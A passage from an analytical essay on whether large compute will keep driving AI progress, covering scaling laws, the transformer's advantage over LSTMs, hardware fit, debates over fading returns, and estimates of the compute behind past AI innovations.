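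Reinforcement learning might answer this complaint, because a model that attempts tasks can discover things that nobody wrote down. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, is less sure. He describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. He argues that this work would be pointless if human-like learners were close. Adding one skill after another looks rather like the hand-building that Sutton criticised, although the model still learns each skill from practice.

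Even if Sutton is right, his argument gives more reason to expect that AI will keep using large amounts of compute than that it will keep using any particular method. Hidden Markov models replaced rival methods by using more computation, and were then replaced by a method that used even more. By the same reasoning, transformative AI should take a lot of compute to train, but it need not be a language model.

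### A small but predictable return

Sutton's argument concerns decades. Companies also needed a reason to spend ten times as much on their next model, and scaling laws gave them one. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that a language model's loss (its average prediction error per token) falls along a regular curve as developers add compute. In its simplest form, the law is:

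L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that researchers fit to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed law, usually named after their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

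Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reproduce it with these values:

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the network.
- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E, set at 1.69, is the irreducible loss. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so this much error would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.
- A and B, at 406.4 and 410.7, set the size of the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data.
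- α and β, at 0.34 and 0.28, set how quickly those penalties shrink as N and D grow.

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the parameter term is about 0.07 and the data term about 0.09, so the predicted loss is about 1.86. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would still have a loss of about 1.78. Developers therefore have to increase parameters and data together. In the best proportion, the law gives the following results.

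| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Part above the irreducible loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.45 |
| 10²³ | 2.00 | 0.31 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.84 | 0.15 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the avoidable error. The total loss falls by 6%, then 5%, then 3%, because a growing share of what remains can't be removed. But even a small fall can matter, because the loss is an average over tokens. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.09 per token. Over 100 tokens, that makes the probability the model assigns to the passage about 12,000 times higher.

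The returns are poor in proportion to the money, but a company can estimate them before it pays. It trains a series of small models, fits the curve, and reads off the loss to expect from a large one. Suppose it can spend $90 million either on making a $10 million run ten times larger or on a new method that would be worth just as much but has a one in ten chance of working. The larger run is the better choice for that model. (The new method has one advantage that this comparison leaves out, which is that the company could use it again in every later model, while it has to buy the compute each time.)

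The early evidence also encouraged investors. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network when OpenAI announced it in 2020. Gwern writes that many people expected the extra size to bring little or no benefit, but the benefits of increasing size continued.

However, companies could predict only the loss, while customers pay for abilities. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims that people often treat as one. The claim that loss falls as a power of compute makes exact predictions, so an experiment can refute it. The claim that new abilities appear as the loss falls doesn't specify which abilities or when, so they argue that it can't be refuted. Investors in the early 2020s were relying on both claims.

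Both laws are now mainly of historical interest. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger networks. With ten times the compute, their formula calls for about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues, in the Chinchilla paper, found that the two should grow about equally. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to several causes, including the small size of his models. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that even the shape of the curve may partly reflect overly constrained fits. Companies have also stopped following the Chinchilla recipe closely, and now train some models on up to 100 times as much data as it recommends for their size, because a smaller network is cheaper to run.

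Much of the extra compute now goes into reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that later training alone therefore drove 18 months of improvement. There is no equally dependable law relating compute to gains for this kind of training. In its August 2026 analysis *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought says it knows of no work that gives a clean relationship between the two.

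Reinforcement learning probably works much better on large models, because training can only reinforce successes that occur. In 64 attempts, a model that solves a problem one time in ten will produce about six successes to learn from, while a model that solves it one time in 100,000 will almost certainly produce none. A developer therefore needs to start with a fairly capable model, and so far such models have been expensive.

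Companies can also use more compute when a model answers, by letting it reason for longer. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces OpenAI's charts for o1, in which accuracy on a mathematics test rises smoothly with training compute and answering compute, but only with the logarithm of each. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor, such as ten. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that extra answering compute can stand in for training compute, though it notes that the two may differ in kind.

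So companies still have some reason to expect more compute to help, but their predictions are less exact than they were for pretraining. Checking a scaling curve before paying for a large run could also help a new method gain adoption. If its loss fell more steeply than the transformer's across a series of small models, a company would have evidence for switching before it risked much money.

### Gains that grow with scale

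A steeper curve of that kind may explain how the transformer came to dominate. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had reduced the compute needed to pretrain a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They measured how much more compute a transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach the same loss without each improvement.

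| Improvement | Compute saved |
| --- | --- |
| A newer activation function (the rule that shapes each unit's output) | 1.17-fold |
| A newer way of representing each token's position | 1.44-fold |
| Rescaling the network's signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| A newer algorithm for adjusting the parameters | 1.67-fold |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | Less than 1.05-fold |

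None of these gains comes close to explaining a factor of 22,000, and they overlap. When the researchers multiplied the individual gains, including the move to transformers, they got 21.7-fold, but a direct comparison of the old and new systems gave only 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts were designed for a different engine, so this test would overstate how much the modern engine improved the car.

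They then compared how LSTMs and modern transformers improve with scale. The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. They trained both designs at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text, and tuned each separately. They also trained a "retro" transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017.

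The curves were compared after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9. When the remaining loss was 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. When the remaining loss was 2.5, which is better performance, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. The retro transformer's curve was almost as steep as the modern one's, so the improvements since 2017 helped by roughly the same factor at every size.

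The gap grows because the remaining loss fell faster with compute for the modern transformer (as compute to the power −0.093) than for the LSTM (−0.067). A transformer can therefore match an LSTM trained with compute C using compute that grows only as C^(0.067 ÷ 0.093), or about C^0.72. The transformer's advantage is C divided by that amount, so it grows as about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the advantage about 1.9 times larger.

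Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else together by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these gains multiply, their shares are best compared on a log scale, where the first two changes make up 88% of the total. On this account, those two changes explain most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, and they would have helped far less if nobody had scaled up.

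The paper extrapolates very far from its final experiments, which took three days on eight graphics chips. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post about an earlier version, objected that the paper's LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP while its conclusions extended to 10²³. The revised version's conclusions stop at 10²², which still leaves a gap of about five orders of magnitude. The researchers also show that if the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with curves that still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. In every variation they tried, the same two changes accounted for most of the gain.

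Better tuning might narrow the gap between the LSTM and the transformer, since the LSTM tested was a plain version and few researchers have studied how best to enlarge one. The tests could also understate the gap, because they used passages of only 128 tokens, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) attributes the transformer's better scaling partly to its use of long contexts. The comparison with history also assumes that companies followed Kaplan's recipe and then Chinchilla's, which nobody can confirm for many models.

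Better data is the main competing explanation. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment that took one publicly known model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and paired each recipe with each dataset. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test datasets, and they left data out of their total because they thought earlier estimates were too uncertain.

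The two results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found that changes to the model since about 2019 save little compute at small scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that these changes mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, since a network that trains well on a few chips can become unstable or run out of memory on thousands. It also warns that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute and hurt at high compute. Epoch AI concludes that data and methods whose benefits depend on scale both matter, and that neither seems to account for the whole gain.

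Some later inventions, like the transformer, probably save a larger share of compute as scale increases. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues counted this as a fixed twofold saving. Forethought cites two studies, one that estimated a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. These estimates disagree, but both studies found that the saving grows with compute.

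If important inventions look modest until someone runs them at large scale, a small group may struggle to recognise the next one or benefit from it. (How much compute researchers needed to discover earlier inventions is a separate question.) This counts somewhat against Steven Byrnes's expectation that the next method will need about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, although nobody has tested a method like the one he has in mind. But the same study gives little reason to think the transformer will last. One change of architecture accounted for 72% of the measured gain, and later refinements added little at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on finding fundamentally new architectures.

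### Fit with the available chips

In her 2020 paper *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, an AI researcher formerly at Google DeepMind and Cohere, argued that ideas in AI often succeed or fail because of how well they suit existing hardware, whatever their merits (as summarised by Kahn, 2026, in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). If so, the transformer's success doesn't show that it is the best method, since a better one may have failed because it ran slowly on the chips available.

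The transformer suits modern chips. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, have to process text in order because they update a summary at each word before reading the next. During training, a transformer can process every position in a document at once. Graphics chips do huge numbers of calculations simultaneously, so a transformer can make full use of them, while a recurrent network leaves them idle much of the time.

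Suppose a new method needs half as many FLOP as a transformer but can use only 5% of a chip's capacity, while the transformer uses 40%. Training the new method would take four times as long. A company that rents chips by the hour would reject it, even though it needs less arithmetic.

The MIT experiments help separate this explanation from the previous one. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead of hours, so the transformer gained no advantage in their tests from using the chips more fully. It still needed 29 times less compute than the LSTM at the better level of performance. Suitable chips may have helped the transformer spread quickly, but on this evidence it would have beaten the LSTM without them.

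Hardware could still have had an indirect effect. Researchers worked on transformers partly because they ran well on existing hardware. The MIT researchers note that learning how best to scale transformers took many years and that another architecture might need similar effort. Comparisons will therefore tend to favour a mature method over a neglected one, even when they count only arithmetic operations. Experiments also cannot test methods that researchers never developed because no chip suited them.

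If hardware explains much of the transformer's dominance, that dominance should be hard to break in the next few years and easier to break after that. Chips take years to design and manufacture, and companies have already bought enormous numbers of the present kind. A new method that appears before 2031 will have a much better chance if, like the transformer, it consists mostly of large calculations that can run in parallel. It could then run on most of the chips used for language models, as Byrnes suggested in arguing that a new approach would inherit existing data centres.

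### One model for many jobs

Large models also have an economic advantage, because a company can sell the same model to many people for different purposes. Keller and Eisenmann describe how developers used to train a separate network for each task, such as translation or judging whether a review was positive, usually on examples labelled by people. A language model learns from unlabelled text and can then handle a wide range of tasks, including many that its developers never specifically trained it for.

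Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to develop and a specialised model for any one job costs $5 million. For a single job, the specialised model is 200 times cheaper. But if customers use the general model for 1,000 jobs, its development costs $1 million per job, which makes it cheaper than building a specialised model for each. Its developer can also charge for jobs too rare to justify their own model. The general model can be cheaper overall even if it learns every job inefficiently.

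Specialised or small models can still be the better choice for some tasks. According to Keller and Eisenmann, people still prefer an older transformer design for machine translation, a task that is common enough to support specialised systems and well suited to that design. A large general model also costs more per use because it does more arithmetic per token. A customer with one simple task and millions of requests a day may be better off with a small model, perhaps one trained to imitate a large one.

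This explanation would apply to any system that could do many jobs, so it suggests that a successor to language models is more likely to be broad and expensive than narrow and cheap. Language models could still be replaced by the learner that Ilya Sutskever imagines, which starts with little knowledge but can pick up any job. Such a system would serve even more customers and might need less training before release.

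### Are the returns fading?

All these explanations, except perhaps the one about chips, assume that extra compute will remain useful. Hooker now doubts this. Her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog post about the essay, the investor Dubach reports that Hooker found the same pattern in two years of results from a public leaderboard.

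She gives much of the credit to techniques that add little training compute, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, letting it reason step by step, or having it learn from a stronger model. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent", a phrase Dubach quotes.

Her comparisons don't quite support her conclusion, because a model's parameter count isn't the same as the compute used to train it. AI Snake Oil pointed out that developers had been making models smaller and training them for longer. A smaller model trained on enough data can take more compute than a much larger one. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes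 about 4 × 10²³.

The winning models in her examples are also newer, and they show that developers have learned to do more with a given number of parameters. To show that scale no longer helps, she would need to compare a small and a large model built with equally good methods. In scaling experiments that make this comparison, the larger run still does better. Learning from a stronger model doesn't remove the need for large compute either, because somebody has to train the stronger model first.

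Another argument for fading returns is based on the scaling laws. Three researchers at MIT modelled the difference between a leading model and a "meek" one with a fixed budget. In their simulation, as MIT Sloan describes it, the leading developer increases its compute about 3.6-fold each year while the other spends only $1,000. The leader's advantage grows for about five years and then shrinks, because the leading model has less left to gain as it approaches the irreducible loss, while the cheap model still has plenty of room to improve.

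The conclusion depends on measuring the advantage by loss. A small difference in loss might separate a system that can finish a month's research from one that can't. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that relatively small improvements may unlock valuable or dangerous abilities, and that shrinking gains may still justify rising costs. The MIT work on algorithms adds another difficulty. If new methods save much more compute at large scale than at small scale, the leading developer benefits more from each one, and the cheap model should catch up more slowly.

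CSET also gives an example that supports Hooker's view. An extrapolation suggested that a billion-dollar version of one model would score about 80% on a test and a trillion-dollar version about 90%. Users had already exceeded both scores by finding better ways to apply existing models.

The recent evidence is mixed. Sutskever called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said another age of research would follow (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). Hooker told Kahn in February 2026 that most laboratories wouldn't quadruple the size of their models each year because the architecture was becoming saturated. Both run companies betting on other approaches, which gives them an incentive to say this, though they may have started those companies because they already believed it. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without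 much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason.

But some of the apparent slowdown in pretraining may have been temporary. SemiAnalysis attributes OpenAI's long reliance on GPT-4o to pretraining problems that the company has since fixed. When many people in the industry had begun to say that model scaling was finished, AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* called that conclusion premature and criticised industry leaders for changing their minds so readily. Capabilities then rose quickly in 2026, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, and OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra partly to advances in pretraining. Since companies don't publish how much compute they used, outsiders can't tell how much of that rise came from scale.

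Developers are also finding new ways to use compute when the old ones stop producing gains. The supply of text for pretraining is limited, which forces developers to train on the same text repeatedly. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* reports that when text is repeated, looping (reusing the same layers, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does) works better than adding parameters, and that the best number of loops rises with compute. If other companies adopt looping, AI could stay just as expensive to develop.

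Much of this dispute is about whether returns are diminishing, which the scaling laws have predicted since 2020. The cost and ownership of transformative AI depend more on whether a developer with ten times its rivals' compute still gets a better model. The clearest evidence that it doesn't would be a small company matching the best current models across a wide range of work, with far less compute and without training on those models' output. Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million, far less than the largest companies spend, to try to build systems that adapt to each task without expensive retraining.

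## How new methods emerged when research was cheaper

Inventing a new AI method may not take the enormous compute needed to train a leading model. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and reported experiments run on one machine with eight graphics chips. If new methods still need so little compute, a small team could change the leading kind of AI before the end of 2031. If inventing one now takes thousands of chips, only a few companies could do it, and they have good reasons to stay with their current methods.

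### Seventy years of training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the compute used to train 123 notable systems built since 1952. Until about 2010, the compute used for a typical system doubled every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, so researchers seem mostly to have used whatever faster computers came along. Growth then sped up as deep learning spread. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies trained a few systems with roughly 100 times as much compute as the rest. Epoch AI has since expanded the dataset to several times as many systems.

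| Period | Systems counted | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1952 to 2010 | All notable systems | 1.5-fold | 21.3 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010 to 2022 | Systems of ordinary size | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Exceptionally large systems | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010 to May 2024 | The ten largest at any time | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months | Epoch AI |
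| 2018 to May 2024 | The ten largest at any time | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months | Epoch AI |
| 2020 to 2026 | Leading language models | 5-fold | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

The estimates for the largest systems differ because researchers selected the systems differently. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the exceptionally large ones by eye and then found a threshold that matched, while Epoch AI counts any system that ranked among the ten largest when it came out. Earlier studies differed even more. One, based on 15 systems, found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and another concluded that growth had almost stalled by 2020. The trends for the largest systems are based on so few cases that two Go programs from 2017 can change them. But in every estimate in the table, the doubling time since 2010 is less than half of what it was before.

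AlexNet, the transformer, GPT-3 and xAI's Grok 4 show how far this growth has gone. AlexNet's developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips, each capable of about 1.6 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, the training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For the transformer, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the training compute for every model in the original paper. The figures for GPT-3 and Grok 4, whose training run was the largest publicly known in July 2026, come from Epoch AI.

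| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 2012 | About 5 × 10¹⁷ | |
| Transformer, all models in the paper | June 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 80 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 7,500 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,700 |

Carbon emissions provide a rough check on the AlexNet estimate. Stanford's AI institute estimates that training emitted 0.01 tons for AlexNet and 588 tons for GPT-3, or about 59,000 times as much (Stanford HAI, 2025). GPT-3 used about 600,000 times as much compute. Chips became about 40% more energy-efficient each year, or about 13-fold between the two systems, which is enough to explain the roughly tenfold difference between these ratios.

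Grok 4 therefore took about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet. That is fivefold growth a year for 13 years, but the pace along this path was uneven. It was about 20-fold a year from the transformer to GPT-3, because language models started so far behind other AI in compute. According to an estimate that Sevilla and colleagues cite, GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. If that is right, AlphaGo Zero took about 5,000 times as much as all the transformer paper's experiments together. So the transformer took little compute to develop even by the standards of 2017.

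### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

In his interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever divided recent AI history into three periods, with approximate dates. The first, from 2012 to 2020, was an "age of research" in which people tried many ideas to see what would happen. The second, from 2020 to 2025, was an "age of scaling" in which nearly all companies followed the same recipe because they knew it would improve with more compute and data. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers".

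He argues that research needs some compute but not the largest amount available. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he compares to about two modern ones. Barnett puts the number at eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. In the 1990s, he says, researchers had good ideas but could test them only on a tiny scale, so the results convinced nobody. He thinks there are now more companies than ideas.

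The history of training compute only partly fits these periods. Compute in the largest training runs grew fastest during Sutskever's age of research, and Epoch AI finds that this growth slowed around 2018 and did not speed up in 2020. But Sutskever was mainly describing how researchers spent their effort, and the history of language models fits his description better. Language models reached the scale of the largest AI systems in about mid-2020, close to the launch of GPT-3. After that, companies used their largest training runs for language models, whereas the largest run of 2017 had produced a Go program.

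Invention also continued during the age of scaling. Of the 36 innovations that Barnett studied, 26 date from 2020 to 2024. Most of them refined the transformer or made it cheaper to train, which is compatible with Sutskever's view that everyone was working on the same recipe. OpenAI's o1, which appeared in 2024, is harder to reconcile with that view because it changed how companies train their leading models.

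It is too early to say whether the field has returned to research. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run a year after its release. Pretraining may have stopped growing so quickly, or companies may just no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate its size. Sutskever predicted in November 2025 that 100 times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, companies will reach that scale in late 2028, so at least this prediction should be testable before 2031.

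### From first paper to frontier

Convolutional networks, the design behind AlexNet, took the longest to catch on. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten digits. The network had about 65,000 connections and processed about 168,000 digits in training, counting repeats. At six operations per connection per digit, training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Training AlexNet 23 years later took nearly eight million times as much compute.

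The delay fits Sutskever's account of the 1990s, though compute wasn't the only thing missing. AlexNet also needed ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers first released in 2009. After AlexNet showed what these networks could do, researchers scaled them up quickly. AlphaGo, which chose its moves with convolutional networks, appeared three years later. Sevilla and colleagues date a trend in large systems from AlphaGo, starting at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, 8,000 times AlexNet's compute.

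The transformer's main component, attention, came from a 2014 paper on machine translation. Attention lets a network give more weight to the words that matter most for its next step. The 2017 paper built a whole network around it and removed the recurrent part of earlier designs. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) argue in *The Transformer Paradigm* that this change introduced a new principle of inference, because a transformer constructs some of its operations from the text it is reading, while others stay fixed after training. If they are right, experiments on eight chips were enough to produce a different kind of system.

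Those experiments weren't enough to show how important the transformer was. Patel pointed out, and Sutskever agreed, that it didn't become famous immediately, and that researchers adopted it as it kept working with more and more compute. OpenAI used it to build GPT-1 in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, by which time the compute had risen 7,500-fold. GPT-4, in 2023, took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

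Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning reached frontier models faster. In 2022, researchers showed that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps, and another group trained a model on its own written reasoning when it led to the right answer. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method with its R1 model, and by mid-2025 Google, Anthropic and xAI all sold reasoning models.

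OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute o1 took. Epoch AI declines to estimate it, but thinks OpenAI probably started from a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is almost a million times the compute used for the transformer paper. DeepSeek, which has published more, reported that turning its V3 model into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with about 2.8 million to train V3. For a developer that already had a strong model, the new method added only about 5% to the compute already spent.

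| Method | Early version | Convincing result | Frontier scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep convolutional networks | Digit reader, 1989 (6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP) | AlexNet, 2012 (about 5 × 10¹⁷) | AlphaGo, 2015 (about 4 × 10²¹) |
| Transformer | Attention, 2014 (no estimate) | Transformer paper, 2017 (4 × 10¹⁹) | GPT-3, 2020 (3 × 10²³) |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | Training on a model's own reasoning, 2022 (no estimate) | o1, 2024 (undisclosed) | Leading models of several companies, 2025 (undisclosed) |

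By these dates, work on the idea took 23 years for convolutional networks, about three for the transformer and about two and a half for reasoning. Scaling up took three years for each of the first two and less than one for reasoning. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the starting dates are debatable. Dating the transformer from the recurrent networks of the 1980s, for example, would give a much longer delay. The table also includes only methods that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many promising ideas researchers tested and dropped.

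### What existing data centres can shorten

Developers spent much of the scale-up obtaining hardware and learning how to use it. Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown around 2018 is that earlier experiments had been small compared with the available hardware, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Above about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. A new method now being tested in small experiments would again have a great deal of existing hardware to scale up on.

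Training GPT-3 would no longer be a large project. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster of 10,000 running at 40% of top speed could repeat the training in about 21 hours. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the same efficiency, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days, if developers could spread the work across all its chips.

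Suppose a team gets a convincing result with 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, as the transformer's inventors did. Reaching Grok 4's scale would take about 12 million times as much compute, which four runs could cover if each were about 60 times larger than the last. Epoch AI estimates that companies have little reason to make any training run longer than about nine months. If the final run took that long and each earlier one took three months, including time to study the results and fix problems, the team would reach that scale in 18 months, compared with eight years for the transformer. An 18-month delay would support Steven Byrnes in his exchange with quinn, and it is shorter than the two years that already weakened the case for current methods in the earlier Lindy calculation.

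The 18-month estimate depends on a company lending the team its chips and on the method running well on them. If the method needed new chips, or more capacity than exists, the wait would be much longer, since a gigawatt-scale data centre alone takes about two years to build. Even a method that reached Grok 4's scale might fall short of transformative AI.

Existing hardware can also shorten the work of developing an idea, but only where researchers are waiting for compute. With a single H100, LeCun's group could have tested a network the size of AlexNet within an hour. Faster chips might not have led to the transformer much sooner, because its inventors also had to think of building a network without recurrence.

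### What 36 innovations cost

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow the invention of better methods. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. The list covers changes to the network and the training process, ways of preparing data, scaling laws, and ways of making calculations more efficient or dividing them among many chips. He selected innovations by use rather than by citations because a paper can be widely cited without affecting any leading model.

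For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, then added up the results. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some papers left out details he needed, and he got a few figures directly from their authors.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the paper (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
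| A combined way of dividing training among many chips | 2021 | Negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's attention design that needs less memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of them rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that it still learns. They may still need hundreds of chips for a short time, as the 2021 innovation in the table did.

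Among the others, the compute used in each paper grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The combined speed of the chips grew about 2.1-fold a year, which is why Barnett summarizes the requirements as doubling each year. Computation per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used for a frontier model in 2025.

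Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that such strict limits alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow the invention of new methods. The result also suggests that a group with a modest budget could have made many of the discoveries behind today's models.

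The innovations that took less compute are mostly older, however. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, at least 1,600 times as much as the transformer. The figure for eight H100s is also less certain than the one for GPT-2, because Barnett's table lists no hardware for 13 of the innovations, and 10 of those 13 took more than 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s at 40% of top speed would need over a month to run an experiment of 10²² FLOP, and about a year for one of 10²³.

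Researchers may be using more compute because they have more chips, rather than because discoveries have become harder to make. Barnett found that researchers with more chips run larger experiments. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has also been growing 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as the compute in these papers. Barnett notes that researchers with less hardware would probably run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones earlier.

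### What the count leaves out

Published papers rarely mention failed attempts, so Barnett's figures are a lower limit on the compute researchers used, and the true amounts could be much higher. Epoch AI found that companies' final training runs are a small share of their research and development compute. The share is about 12% for the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its video models, and similar for OpenAI. The ratio may be different for papers. If every figure in Barnett's table were ten times higher, the number of innovations within GPT-2's compute would fall from about half to 15 of the 36, and the transformer would still be among them.

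Unpublished research could raise or lower estimates of how much compute it takes to develop new methods. Barnett studied open models because their developers explain what they did, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret. These companies have the most compute and probably run the largest experiments, but they may also have found improvements that took little compute and that nobody else knows about.

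The study also excludes reinforcement learning and everything else that happens after pretraining. When Barnett wrote, these stages generally took much less compute, so he thought experiments on them might be cheaper. Developers have since expanded them greatly. Sutskever explains that reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute because a model produces a very long attempt and learns relatively little from it. DeepSeek's figures suggest that a new method of this kind can still be cheap to try if the team starts with a strong model. A small team can now download one for free from DeepSeek or several other companies.

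The most serious omission is ideas that prove useful only at large scale. Barnett counts the compute used in the paper that introduced an innovation, but other researchers often ran the larger tests later. For instance, the transformer's inventors saw only a small part of its advantage, which grows with compute.

Patel asked Sutskever how his company, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer without the compute its rivals had. By public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Sutskever's company had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their compute among many products and lines of research, and that nobody needs the largest possible scale to show that a different approach works. He may be right about a method that is clearly better from the start, but for one like the transformer, a team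 would need enough compute to test it over a wide range of sizes before its advantage showed.

### Who would see a new method coming

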